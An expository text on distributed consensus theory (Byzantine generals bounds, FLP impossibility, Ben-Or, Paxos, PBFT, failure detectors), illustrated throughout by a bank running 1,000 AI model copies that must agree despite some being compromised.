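No method works for three generals if one is a traitor, and a simulation argument extends this result to larger groups. Suppose a protocol allowed 999 copies to tolerate 333 traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating 333 of the copies, including the messages between them. If one general is a traitor, at most 333 simulated copies misbehave, which the protocol can handle. The copies that the two loyal generals simulate will all obey the same order, so the generals can obey it too. Since this is impossible, the protocol for 999 copies cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out a protocol for any group of n members with f traitors when 3 ≤ n ≤ 3f, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 members, or 1,000 members when f = 333.

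The generals in this argument resemble data centres. If an attacker who breaks into a data centre can control every copy there, the number of copies in each centre matters. With four centres of 250 copies, the bank can lose one centre and stay within the limit of 333. If the same 1,000 copies are split across three centres, at least one must hold 334 or more, so a single break-in there could exceed the limit.

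The limit of 333 also follows from quorum arithmetic. Suppose a copy acts on a decision only once a quorum supports it. A simple majority of 501 was large enough when copies could only crash or lose contact. But two majorities may share only two copies, and if both are compromised, they can support "start" in one majority and "cancel" in the other. Pease and colleagues instead use sets of more than (n + f)/2 members. With n = 1,000 and f = 333, a quorum needs more than 666.5 copies, so at least 667. Any two quorums then share at least 667 + 667 − 1,000 = 334 copies. At most 333 of these are compromised, so at least one is correct, and a correct copy doesn't support two conflicting decisions.

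The 667 correct copies can also form a quorum on their own, so the faulty ones can't block a decision by refusing to take part. With 334 faulty copies, a quorum would need 668 members, but only 666 copies would be correct. The bank would have to choose between quorums that might make contradictory decisions and quorums that the faulty copies could block.

These numbers apply to faulty copies, whatever the cause. An attacker who can compromise one copy may not find it hard to compromise 334, and a flaw that all copies share could affect all 1,000 at once.

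### How four generals agree

Lamport and colleagues also found an algorithm that works whenever n is at least 3f + 1. They call it OM(m), for "oral messages" with up to m traitors. In OM(1), the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he received. Every lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. The table shows one run with a traitorous lieutenant and one with a traitorous commander.

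| | Lieutenant 3 is a traitor | The commander is a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 | attack, attack, attack | attack, retreat, retreat |
| Reports that Lieutenant 1 has | attack, attack, retreat | attack, retreat, retreat |
| Reports that Lieutenant 2 has | attack, attack, retreat | attack, retreat, retreat |
| Reports that Lieutenant 3 has | (traitor) | attack, retreat, retreat |
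| Decision of the loyal lieutenants | attack | retreat |

In the first run, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one lie. With only three generals, he would have one true report and one lie. In the second run, the commander sends conflicting orders, but all the lieutenants are loyal and pass them on truthfully, so they all have the same reports. If a traitor stays silent, the lieutenants act as if he had sent "retreat".

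The commander sends three messages and each lieutenant sends two, which makes nine in total.

Two traitors require seven generals and a third stage of messages. In *Lamport's Byzantine Generals algorithm in Python*, Trencseni (2025) shows what goes wrong without the third stage. The commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 to attack and the other three to retreat. Lieutenant 6, the second traitor, tells the first three that he was ordered to retreat, and tells Lieutenants 4 and 5 that he was ordered to attack. Lieutenant 1 has three reports of each kind, so he follows the rule for a tie and retreats. Lieutenant 4 has four reports of "attack" and two of "retreat", so he attacks.

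The lieutenants don't know who the traitors are, so in the third stage they check every report by asking one another what its sender told them. They find that Lieutenant 6 said "retreat" to three of them and "attack" to two, and all settle on "retreat" as his report. Lieutenant 4 then also has a tie and retreats. The commander sends 6 messages, and the lieutenants send 6 × 5 = 30 in the second stage and 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 in the third, for a total of 156.

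The number of messages grows very quickly as the group gets larger. Thirteen generals with four traitors send 108,384 messages. For 1,000 copies with 333 traitors, the number of messages in the last stage alone would have more than 970 digits.

This growth comes from OM(m) and is not necessary for tolerating traitors. In the same year, Dolev et al. (1982) published an algorithm that also works without signatures. It takes 2f + 3 rounds, or 669 for f = 333, but communication grows only polynomially with the size of the group. *Bounds on information exchange for Byzantine agreement* proves that without signatures, the number of messages in the worst case must still grow at least in proportion to n × f.

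### What signatures change

The three generals fail because Lieutenant 1 can't check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. They can tolerate one traitor if the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature. A traitorous Lieutenant 2 can then no longer invent an order to retreat. A traitorous commander can still sign two different orders, but both lieutenants will see this when they exchange them, and they can follow a rule they agreed in advance, such as "retreat if the commander contradicts himself".

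In larger groups, traitors can still cause trouble by withholding a signed order. Suppose the protocol has two rounds and the commander is a traitor. He sends nothing in the first round, and in the second he sends only Lieutenant 1 a signed order to attack. Lieutenant 1 has no time left to show the order to anyone. He attacks while the others, who have received nothing, retreat.

Danny Dolev and Ray Strong published a solution in 1983, which Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog, explains step by step. Every general who passes on an order adds his own signature. In round k, a general accepts an order only if k different generals have signed it, beginning with the commander. The protocol lasts f + 1 rounds. If a loyal general accepts an order before the last round, he signs it and sends it to everyone, so all the others accept it by the next round. If he accepts it in the last round,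 it has f + 1 signatures. At least one of these is from another loyal general, who has already sent the order to everyone. So all loyal generals end up with the same orders. If there is exactly one order, they obey it. Otherwise, they follow the rule agreed in advance.

This works with any number of traitors. It also needs far fewer messages than OM(m). Two different orders are enough to prove that the commander is a traitor, so no general needs to pass on more than two. A thousand copies would therefore send at most about two million messages per order.

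Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar algorithm in 1982. Decentralized Thoughts notes that their description doesn't explicitly require generals to reject an order that arrives too late for its number of signatures, although their later discussion of timing gives a waiting time for each number. The requirement matters because a signature proves who signed a message but not when it arrived. For the same reason, a copy that was offline during the protocol can't work out the result from the signed orders alone. It has to ask the others, and if half or more of them may be faulty, it doesn't know whom to believe.

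Signatures require each member to know the others' public keys, the numbers used to check signatures, before the protocol starts. Roughgarden remarks in his lecture notes that the one-third limit shows how important this kind of trusted setup is. An attacker who could give different keys to different members, or register many fake members, would undermine the protocol.

Members must also number their orders so that an attacker can't replay yesterday's signed "start" tonight. How strong the signatures must be depends on the threat. Lamport calls the signatures in the 1980 paper a metaphor. If processors fail only at random, a simple code that a broken machine is unlikely to produce by accident is enough, and he complains that many engineers rejected good designs because they thought the designs required computationally demanding cryptography. The bank does need such cryptography, because its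 attacker may be trying to forge messages.

A valid signature doesn't show that a vote is honest. Copy 803 uses its own valid key to sign whatever message the planted instruction specifies, so signatures help less when the copies have to agree on their own inputs than when they relay a single order. Suppose 500 copies have the input "start" and the other 500 have "cancel". If the second half were compromised, the first half would have to start, because all correct copies would have the input "start". If the first half were compromised, the second half would have to cancel. If all 1,000 were correct, they would all have to do the same thing. The copies can't tell these three cases apart, because compromised copies can follow the protocol perfectly with a false input and sign every message.

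When the decision has to follow the inputs of the correct copies, those copies must be a majority, so n copies can include f faulty ones only if n is at least 2f + 1. With signatures and a known bound on message delays, 1,000 copies can tolerate 499 faulty ones. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents protocols that reach this limit.

### Rounds and connections

Both OM(m) and the signed protocols take f + 1 rounds. Lamport and colleagues credit Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch with proving that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer. Aspnes traces the version for signed messages to Dolev and Strong. As another post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains, the limit holds even if members can only crash, provided that at least two stay correct.

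The simplest case is a group of three or more copies, one of which may crash. Such a group can't always agree after a single round of messages. If it could, a chain of runs like the one for lost messages would lead to a contradiction. In the first run, all inputs are "start" and nothing fails, so all copies start. In the next, copy 1 crashes just before sending its last message. Only the intended receiver notices. Some other correct copy sees the same as before and still starts, so the receiver must start too. The decision also stays the same as copy 1's other messages are removed one at a time, its input is changed to "cancel" while it is silent, and its messages are restored. After the same steps for every other copy, all inputs are "cancel" and nothing has failed, yet all copies start, which violates validity.

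A second round would let the copies learn which messages were missing, but if two copies may crash, the second crash can keep some of them from learning this. Each additional crash the protocol must tolerate requires another round.

For the bank, f = 333 means 334 rounds. Suppose that a message takes up to two seconds, a copy needs up to one second to respond, and the clocks differ by at most a tenth of a second. By Lamport and colleagues' formula, a copy must wait up to 3.1 seconds per round, or a little over 17 minutes in total. Ordinary software can relay the messages, so the model doesn't have to reason again in each round. Synchronised clocks are harder to provide, because keeping them synchronised when some members may be faulty is as difficult as the generals' problem itself.

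Protocols that make random choices are usually much faster. With signatures and a correct majority, the protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* take 10 rounds on average if the attacker must choose which members to corrupt in advance, and 16 if the attacker can choose during the run after seeing what members are about to send. These averages don't depend on the size of the group. Some possible run always takes at least f + 1 rounds, but long runs are very unlikely. If the bank can accept a small chance of a long wait, it doesn't have to plan for 17 minutes every night.

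So far, every copy has been able to contact every other directly. In a real network, some messages pass through other members, which may be traitors. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that without signatures, a network can reach agreement despite f faulty members if and only if it has more than 3f members and its connectivity is at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut some of the others off from each other.

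Suppose all messages between two data centres pass through two gateways. A copy sends "start" through both, but the copy at the other end receives "start" from one gateway and "cancel" from the other. It can't tell which gateway changed the message. With a third gateway, it can accept the version that two gateways deliver. To tolerate 333 faulty copies, the bank would need a connectivity of 667, so every copy would need direct connections to at least 667 others.

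Signatures make this much easier as well. A gateway can't alter a signed message without the receiver noticing, so one path through correct members is enough. Lamport and colleagues show that a signed protocol works with any number of traitors if every pair of correct members is connected by a path of correct members, although longer paths require additional rounds. Signatures also make failed connections less harmful. A failed connection only removes one path under the signed protocol, whereas under OM(m) it can look the same as a failed member and counts toward the number of faults the protocol can tolerate.

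### Hardware that prevents equivocation

Copies may still receive different orders even if the bank writes the order in a single file that they all read. A compromised file server could show different versions of the file to different copies. Even a correct server could cause a disagreement if some copies read the file just before a change and others just after it. Lamport and colleagues warn of a similar problem with connecting all processors to one wire. A faulty device can put a borderline signal on the wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

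Another approach is to give each member a small protected component that it can't tamper with, such as a counter with its own secret key. Before copy 803 can send a vote, the component has to attach a new number, never used before, and sign the vote and number together. If copy 803 tries to tell some copies "start" and others "cancel", the two messages will have different numbers, say 57 and 58. The other copies accept only number 57 as its vote, so they can't accept conflicting votes from it. Copy 803 can still lie about its records, stay silent, or send its vote to only some of the others, so the copies have to pass on the votes they receive.

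The component makes the biggest difference when delays are uncertain. Signatures alone then don't raise the limit above a third, because a copy can't wait for everyone when some of the silent copies may only be slow. With the counters, protocols such as MinBFT need only 2f + 1 members. A simple majority of 501 copies can serve as a quorum again, because even if every copy that two majorities share is compromised, the counters prevent those copies from giving the two majorities different votes under the same number. The table shows how many faulty copies out of 1,000 the bank can tolerate when the copies have to agree on their own inputs.

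| | Known limit on delays | Uncertain delays |
|---|---|---|
| No signatures | 333 | 333 |
| Signatures | 499 | 333 |
| Signatures and protected counters | 499 | 499 |

The bank's higher limit on compromised copies depends on every counter working correctly, including those in the compromised copies. If an attacker learns the secret keys of just two counters, the copies with those counters could vote "start" with 499 correct copies and "cancel" with the other 499, giving both groups a majority of 501. Quorums of 667 don't rely on the counters and would withstand 333 copies that vote both ways.

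Designers often place such components in protected areas of ordinary server processors, which are meant to keep secrets even from the server's owner. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* reported that academic researchers had extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD processors of this kind. The attack required physical access to the server, which the manufacturers don't claim to protect against. A remote attacker who plants instructions in the bank's records doesn't have that access, but a data centre employee might. If the bank rents its servers, the higher limit therefore also depends on how well the company running them controls physical access.

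## What unbounded delay rules out

A protocol that works in rounds, like the one by Dolev and Strong, needs a known limit on delay, because otherwise a copy can't tell when a round is over. The FLP theorem, by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, shows that without such a limit, the possibility of a single crash rules out any guarantee that a group will reach agreement. They issued the result as an MIT report in September 1982 and published the final version in 1985. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* credits it with settling a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

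The theorem assumes favourable conditions in almost every respect except timing. Every message arrives unaltered and exactly once, but it may take any length of time and may overtake earlier ones. The members are deterministic and never lie. A member can send a message to all the others in a single step, so it can't crash halfway through a round of messages. At most one member crashes, but it does so without warning, and the others have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect the crash. Fischer and colleagues consider protocols that never let two members decide differently and that can lead to either "start" or "cancel". They prove that every such protocol has at least one permitted run in which nobody ever decides.

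### Three copies and one silence

Suppose copies A, B and C decide by majority vote. A votes "start", B votes "cancel", and C's deciding vote hasn't arrived. If C has crashed and A and B wait for its vote, they will wait forever.

If A and B stop waiting after five seconds and count C's missing vote as "cancel", they may disagree when C is only slow. Suppose C's vote for "start" reaches A after four seconds and B after six. A counts two votes for "start" and goes ahead, while B cancels. A and B can prevent this by comparing the votes they have before either acts, but then A has to hear from B before it can decide, and if B crashes, A will wait forever.

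Appointing A as leader doesn't remove the problem. If B and C hear nothing from A, it may have crashed before deciding, or it may have decided and started acting, with its announcement still on the way. If they replace A, they may contradict a decision it has already carried out, but if they wait, they depend on a copy that may never answer.

Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous commit protocols of their time all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when the delay of one process can make the whole group wait indefinitely. (Halpern and Moses use the same phrase for a period when records disagree.) Engineers widely believed that such a window was unavoidable, and the theorem proved them right. A protocol can move or shorten the window but can't remove it.

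### The proof

The proof treats a run as a series of configurations, each consisting of everything in the members' memory and all the messages still in transit. A configuration is open if the run can still end in either decision, and settled if only one decision remains possible. (Fischer and colleagues call these "bivalent" and "univalent".) Once any member has decided, the configuration is settled. *Impossibility of asynchronous agreement*, a chapter of lecture notes, presents the proof as a strategy for an adversary who chooses which member acts next and which message it receives. If the adversary can keep the configuration open forever, no member ever decides.

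Suppose some protocol always reaches a decision despite one possible crash. At least one of its initial configurations must be open. If not, the inputs alone would settle every outcome, with some sets of inputs leading to "start" and others to "cancel". We can turn a "start" set into a "cancel" set by changing one copy's input at a time, so one of those changes must reverse the outcome. Say this input belongs to C, and let C crash before it sends anything. A and B must still decide, and they see the same thing whichever input C had, so they make the same decision in both cases. C's input therefore can't have settled the outcome. The Paper Trail compares the protocol that this step rules out to one that collects all the inputs and looks up the answer in a huge table.

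Next, the scheduler has to be able to deliver any waiting message without settling the outcome. Suppose the configuration is open and message m is waiting for A. The scheduler can deliver m immediately or let other steps happen first. If every possible moment of delivery settled the outcome, some would settle it as "start" and others as "cancel", since both decisions are still possible. There would then be two such moments only one step apart. For example, delivering m now would lead to "cancel", but delivering it just after a certain step s would lead to "start". The decision would depend entirely on whether s came before m. This is impossible, whichever copy takes step s:

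- If B or C takes step s, it doesn't affect A's receipt of m. The configuration after both steps is the same in either order, so it can't be settled as "cancel" in one order and "start" in the other.
- If A takes step s, only A knows which came first. Suppose A pauses before doing either. B and C must eventually decide without it, because it may have crashed. If they cancel, the scheduler lets A take step s and then receive m, which should lead to "start". If they start, it delivers m to A first, which should lead to "cancel". Either way, B and C have already made the wrong decision.

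So the scheduler can always deliver m at some moment that leaves the configuration open. To construct the endless run, it starts from an open initial configuration and puts the copies in a queue. It delivers the oldest message waiting for the first copy, choosing a moment that keeps the configuration open, and moves that copy to the back of the queue. It repeats this forever with whichever copy is at the front. Every copy keeps acting and every message arrives, but no copy ever decides.

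No copy crashes in this run. The group fails to decide only because the protocol has to allow for a crash that never happens.

Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if all crashes happen before it begins and more than half the members are alive, even though nobody knows which ones. In a group of 1,000, each copy announces itself and waits to hear from 500 others. It then sends everyone its input and a list of those 500, and waits for the same information from every copy on its list, every copy on their lists, and so on. Waiting is safe because a copy that has announced itself won't crash later. All living copies can then identify the same group of at least 501 copies whose lists name only each other, and they apply an agreed rule to that group's inputs. If a copy could crash after announcing itself, the others might wait for it forever.

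### Flipping coins

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways around the theorem: random choices, timing assumptions, components that detect failures, and stronger means of synchronising than messages alone.

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, let the members flip coins. Faster protocols followed, but Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, still call his the simplest and most elegant. In the version that Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) presents, the group has 2f + 1 members, of which f may crash. The members repeat three steps until they decide:

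1. Each member sends its vote to everyone and waits for f + 1 votes.
2. If these votes are all the same, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise, it sends a blank.
3. It waits for f + 1 of these second messages. If they all propose the same value, it decides on that value. If only some are proposals, it adopts their value as its next vote. If all are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

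Members can't propose different values in the same round, because each value would need f + 1 of the 2f + 1 votes. A member decides only after seeing f + 1 proposals. Every other member also hears from f + 1 members, so it hears at least one of these proposals and adopts its value. In the next round, all members vote for that value and decide.

If A votes "start", B votes "cancel" and C has crashed, A and B both send blanks and flip coins. Half the time their coins match and they decide in the next round. The chance that they are still divided after 20 flips each is about one in a million. The endless run is still possible, since the coins could differ every time, but its probability is zero. Ben-Or's scheduler can use the full history of the run, but it can't prevent a decision because it can't predict the next coin flips.

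The drawback is that the group has no guaranteed deadline for deciding, and large groups may take extremely long. Suppose 499 of 999 copies have crashed and the other 500 are divided. They can propose a value only if all 500 coins land the same way, which takes 2⁴⁹⁹ attempts on average, a number with 151 digits. Ben-Or acknowledges that his protocol may need exponentially many rounds. He also proves that the expected number of rounds stays constant as the group grows if the number of faulty members is at most proportional to the square root of the group's size. With 1,000 coins, heads and tails typically differ by a few dozen, which is a large enough majority if only a few copies are faulty.

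Protocols with a shared coin avoid this problem, because members that flip in the same round all get the same result. A trusted party can create such coins by preparing random bits in advance and splitting each one into pieces, so that the members can read a bit only by combining enough of its pieces. Each bit has to stay secret until the members need it, because a scheduler that knew the next coin could arrange for some members to adopt the opposite value first.

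Ben-Or's version for compromised members works only if less than a fifth of the group is compromised, or at most 199 copies out of 1,000. The protocol in Mostéfaoui, Moumen and Raynal's *Signature-Free Asynchronous Binary Byzantine Consensus* tolerates any number below a third, or up to 333. Its expected running time doesn't depend on the size of the group, and the number of messages grows with the square of the size.

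### Waiting for the network to settle

Designers can also keep the protocol deterministic and assume that message delays will eventually have a limit. Dwork and colleagues describe this assumption, called partial synchrony, as a game. The designer presents a protocol first, and the adversary then picks either the unknown limit on delay or the time when a known limit begins to hold.

The designer can't simply choose a limit and treat every late copy as crashed. If the limit were too short, the protocol might soon count every copy as faulty, and consensus requires nothing of faulty copies. The protocol must stay safe however long messages take, and reach a decision once the network has settled. Dwork and colleagues point out that a protocol which reaches consensus whenever the network eventually settles must be safe at all times. If two copies decided differently while the network was unsettled,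 the network could still settle afterwards, and the protocol would have failed in a run it was supposed to handle.

The network only has to stay reliable long enough for the group to decide. In the protocols by Dwork and colleagues, members take turns leading. If the next leader works, a few rounds are enough. In the worst case, many leaders in a row have crashed, and a decision may take up to 4(n + 1) rounds after the network settles. For 1,000 copies this is 4,004 rounds, or more than three hours at three seconds per round. Dwork and colleagues also describe a change that makes the time proportional to f instead of n.

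A copy may have to keep sending messages even after it has decided. If messages can get lost before the network settles, every protocol that tolerates a crash has a run in which at least one correct copy must keep sending messages forever. This resembles the two generals problem, since a copy that has decided can't be sure that its announcement reached everyone.

Partial synchrony also lowers the number of faults a group can tolerate. If copies can fail only by crashing, a group needs at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes, so 1,000 copies can tolerate 499. To tolerate 500, each half of the group would have to be able to decide alone in case the other half had crashed. If messages between the halves were only slow, one half could decide to start and the other to cancel.

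When members may be compromised, the minimum is 3f + 1, even with signatures. Suppose a protocol allowed 999 copies to tolerate 333 compromised ones. Dwork and colleagues divide the members into three groups, here called P, Q and R, each with 333 copies. They then compare three situations:

- All inputs are "cancel" and R has crashed. P and Q must decide without R, and they must cancel, because R might be working and only slow.
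- All inputs are "start" and P has crashed. By the same reasoning, Q and R must start.
- P has the input "cancel", R has "start", and Q is compromised. Q treats P as it would in the first situation and R as it would in the second. Messages between P and R are slow and arrive only after both have decided. P cancels and R starts.

Signatures don't prevent this because Q signs both contradictory sets of messages with its own keys. P and R could prove that Q is lying by comparing what they received, but neither can wait to hear from the other, because the other group may have crashed. With a known limit on delay, they could wait long enough to compare messages before deciding.

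Delay can come from the processors as well as the network. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof from Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer's *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that tolerating even one crash requires limits on both message delays and the relative speeds of processors. If one copy can reason for an unlimited time before it answers, a perfect network is not enough. The bank can avoid this by letting ordinary software exchange the votes once the models have cast them. It still needs a rule for models that have not voted, such as counting a missing vote as "cancel", and all copies have to agree on which votes were missing.

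### Lists of suspects

Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* separated crash detection from the rest of the protocol. Each copy has a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of other copies that may have crashed. The list may be wrong, it may change repeatedly, and different copies may have different lists.

Even a very inaccurate detector can be enough. If more than half the copies stay correct, they can reach consensus as long as two conditions hold from some moment on. Every crashed copy must be on at least one correct copy's list of suspects, and at least one correct copy must be on no correct copy's list. The detectors may wrongly suspect every other working copy forever. The copies take turns as coordinator, and they reach a decision when the turn comes to a working copy that nobody suspects. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg proved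 in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* that no weaker detector is enough, because any detector that makes consensus possible provides enough information to build one that meets these two conditions.

Most real detectors use timeouts. Each copy regularly sends the others a message to show that it is still running. If the message is late, the others add the copy to their lists. If the message then arrives, they remove the copy and wait longer for its messages in future. Under partial synchrony, the waiting times eventually become long enough for the mistakes to stop. In a fully asynchronous system, each new delay may be longer than the last, so the mistakes may never stop. No other method would work there either, since a detector that met both conditions would make consensus possible and contradict the FLP theorem.

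Failure detectors therefore still need a timing assumption, but they confine it to one component. If the detector fails to meet the conditions, the copies may never decide, but they won't decide differently. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, a distributed systems toolkit that forced wrongly suspected processes to crash, so that every suspicion became true. If the bank did the same, each false alarm would crash a working copy, and a slow network could leave the bank with too few.

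### Paxos

Paxos, which Lamport (2001) explains in *Paxos Made Simple*, is a protocol for members that may crash and restart, on a network that may delay, lose or duplicate messages. Lamport begins with a problem that arises if each member can accept only one value. Suppose a decision needs 501 of the bank's 1,000 copies, and 500 have accepted "cancel", 499 have accepted "start", and the last copy has crashed. The group has decided if that copy accepted "cancel" before crashing, but not if it accepted "start", and the other 999 copies can't find out which it accepted.

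Paxos allows copies to accept more than one proposal and gives each proposal a different number. A copy that wants to propose something goes through two phases:

1. It chooses a number and asks the others to promise that they will reject all proposals with lower numbers. Those that agree also report the highest-numbered proposal they have accepted so far.
2. Once 501 copies have promised, it asks them to accept a value under its number. If any of them reported an earlier proposal, it must use the value of the highest-numbered one. Otherwise, it can choose the value itself.

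The group has decided once 501 copies have accepted the same proposal. In the bank's case, a copy could propose "start" only if it had 1,000 votes to start.

Suppose the 499 copies accepted "start" under number 1 and the 500 accepted "cancel" under number 2. Copy 17 now makes a proposal with number 3 and gets promises from 501 of the 999 working copies. At least two of these accepted "cancel", so copy 17 has to propose "cancel". It doesn't need to know whether the crashed copy had completed a decision to cancel. If it had, the new proposal repeats that decision, and if not, the new proposal can become the decision.

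Once 501 copies have accepted a proposal, any later proposer must hear from at least two of them, so it can't introduce a different value. This works only if the copies remember their promises after a restart, so each copy has to write its answer to permanent storage before sending it.

The endless run from the FLP theorem takes a simple form in Paxos. Copy 12 collects promises for proposal 1. Before it can complete the second phase, copy 640 collects promises for proposal 2, and the others now reject proposal 1. Copy 12 tries again with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2. If the two copies keep alternating this way, the group never decides, even though every copy is working and every message arrives.

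Lamport's solution is to let only one copy, the leader, make proposals. If the leader can reach a majority and gives its proposal a high enough number, the proposal will succeed. The FLP theorem implies that a reliable method of choosing the leader must use randomness or real time, such as timeouts. The method may still temporarily produce two leaders or none. This can delay a decision but can't lead to two different ones, because the safety of Paxos doesn't depend on having a single leader.

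### PBFT

Paxos relies on every member to keep its promises and report truthfully what it has accepted. In 1999, most protocols that could handle compromised members either assumed a known limit on delay or were too slow for practical use, according to Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Their own protocol, PBFT, uses quorums of more than two thirds. With 1,000 copies and up to 333 compromised, a decision takes three steps when the leader works properly:

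1. The leader gives a request the next number in the sequence and sends it to everyone.
2. The other copies tell everyone which request they received under that number. When a copy has matching messages from a quorum of 667, including the leader, it knows that no other request can get a quorum under the same number and leader.
3. The copy tells everyone that it has this evidence. Once 667 copies have said the same, it carries out the request.

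The third step is there in case the leader is replaced. A new leader collects reports from 667 copies. Because any two quorums share a correct copy, for any completed decision at least one of these reports comes from a correct copy that took part in the third step. That copy will report the request. The new leader has to show the others the reports it received, so it can't ignore the request without the others noticing.

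Castro and Liskov describe the protocol as safe in asynchronous environments such as the Internet, but it needs timeouts to decide when to replace a leader, and it is guaranteed to make progress only if messages eventually arrive in time. An attacker who can't compromise 334 copies may still be able to stop all decisions for as long as they keep delaying each new leader's messages until the other copies replace it. These delays wouldn't cause the group to make contradictory decisions.

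### The cost of a decision

A stable Paxos leader can complete the first phase in advance for all future decisions. For each decision, the leader sends the proposal to the other n − 1 copies, receives their answers and announces the result, for a total of 3(n − 1) messages. In PBFT, the leader sends n − 1 messages, the other copies send (n − 1)² in the second step, and all copies together send n(n − 1) in the third. This adds up to 2n(n − 1), not counting the original request and the replies.

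| Copies in the group | Crashes Paxos tolerates | Messages per Paxos decision | Compromised copies PBFT tolerates | Messages per PBFT decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| 100 | 49 | 297 | 33 | 19,800 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 2,997 | 333 | 1,998,000 |

Both protocols are fast when nothing goes wrong. If a message takes 100 milliseconds, the three steps of PBFT take about 0.3 seconds plus processing time, compared with the 17 minutes the bank had to allow for 334 synchronous rounds. This is consistent with the minimum of f + 1 rounds, which applies to the worst case. If 333 compromised copies became leader one after another, PBFT would have to wait for 333 timeouts.

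In 1999, Castro and Liskov ran a file service on PBFT and found it only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated version. This shows that tolerating compromised members doesn't have to slow a service down much. The result can't be carried over to 1,000 copies, because the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size.

The bank can reduce this number in two ways. Copies can send signed votes to the leader instead of to everyone, and the leader can combine them into a single certificate and send it back. With 1,000 copies, doing this for both rounds of votes takes about 5,000 messages, but requires five message delays instead of three. The bank could also let a committee of seven copies decide, using 84 messages, and have the other 993 follow. Since two of the seven may be compromised, each of the other copies would need the same answer from at least three committee members before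 acting on it. An attacker would then need to compromise only three committee members to exceed the limit, instead of 334 copies.

None of these changes helps if the network is still unreliable when the bank's deadline arrives. A copy that has heard of no decision by three in the morning can't safely cancel on its own, because the others may already have decided to start. The bank could stop its copies from accepting new payments until they learn the result, but it can't predict how long that will take.

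## What being identical changes

A copy that has lost contact with the others can still predict much of what they would do by asking what it would do in their place. If the copies generate their output without randomness, or use the same sequence of random numbers, any two with the same inputs will act the same way without exchanging a message.

Being identical settles choices that a plan left open. Suppose the network fails and a bank's instructions don't say which of 20 backup servers should receive the night's records. A thousand people might spread the records over all 20, but a thousand copies that see the same list in the same order all pick the same server. A copy with a note in its memory that server 4 was slow last week may still pick a different one.

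### One rule, two observations

Suppose copies A and B have each checked half of the accounts, and the link between them is down when they have to start or cancel. Each half has a 95% chance of being free of errors, independently of the other. If both copies start, they gain 10 points if all the accounts are free of errors and lose 20 otherwise. If only one starts, they lose 50. If both cancel, they score nothing.

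If each copy follows the rule "start if my half is in order", both start on about 90% of nights, but only one starts on 9.5%, and they average 4.3 points. If both always start, they average 7.1. No other pair of rules does better, so A and B do best by ignoring what they have seen. A single copy that had seen both halves would average 9.0. Although A and B want the same thing and each knows exactly how the other reasons, they score about two points a night less than that single copy because neither has seen the other's half.

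Finding the best rules is easy here because each copy has two possible observations and two possible actions, which makes only 16 pairs of rules to compare. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies the general problem, in which several agents share one reward but each must act on its own observations alone. Their actions together determine the reward and, partly by chance, what happens next. For two or more agents, deciding whether any set of rules earns an expected total reward of at least K in T steps is NEXP-complete.

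NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No method can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and Bernstein and colleagues think the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, where the exponent grows exponentially. The same problem with a single agent that sees everything takes only polynomial time. If that agent sees only part of the situation, the known exact methods take exponential time.

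The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of certain types can fill a square grid when only some types may lie next to each other. In the game, coin flips pick two positions on the grid, and each agent sees one of them and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their answers couldn't belong to one correctly filled grid, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if such a grid exists. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two positions on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024. A rule for playing the game must give a tile for every position, which amounts to filling in the whole grid. With three types of tile, there are 3^1,048,576 ways to do that, a number with about 500,000 digits.

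Identical agents satisfy one condition of this game automatically, since they name the same tile whenever they see the same position. They still need a grid in which all neighbouring tiles fit together, and this requirement makes the question hard. The result concerns the exact best rules in the worst case, so designers may well find rules that are good enough. It also does not apply if the copies can share all their observations freely, because they can then plan as a single agent.

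### Choosing one among equals

Being identical is a problem when the copies have to do different things. If two copies find the same unclaimed task, both may leave it because each thinks the other will probably take it, or both may take it and do the work twice. Copies running Paxos also need to act differently from one another, because Paxos works best when exactly one copy makes proposals.

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processes in a ring cannot elect a leader. Suppose four copies form a ring in which each sends messages to the next. They have no serial numbers, make no random choices and begin with the same memory. In the first round, all four send the same message, so each receives the same message, makes the same calculation and ends in the same state. The same thing happens in every later round. If one copy ever declares itself the leader, the other three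 do so at the same moment, so the ring never has exactly one leader.

Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* gives a slightly different version of Angluin's argument, in which only copies on opposite sides of the ring need to match. If one copy becomes leader, the copy opposite it does too. A scheduler that controls message delays can keep the copies in step, so the result also covers asynchronous rings. In practice, copies rarely have exactly the same memory, and a protocol might use a difference to choose a leader. But it can't guarantee a leader that way, because it also has to work when the copies' memories are identical.

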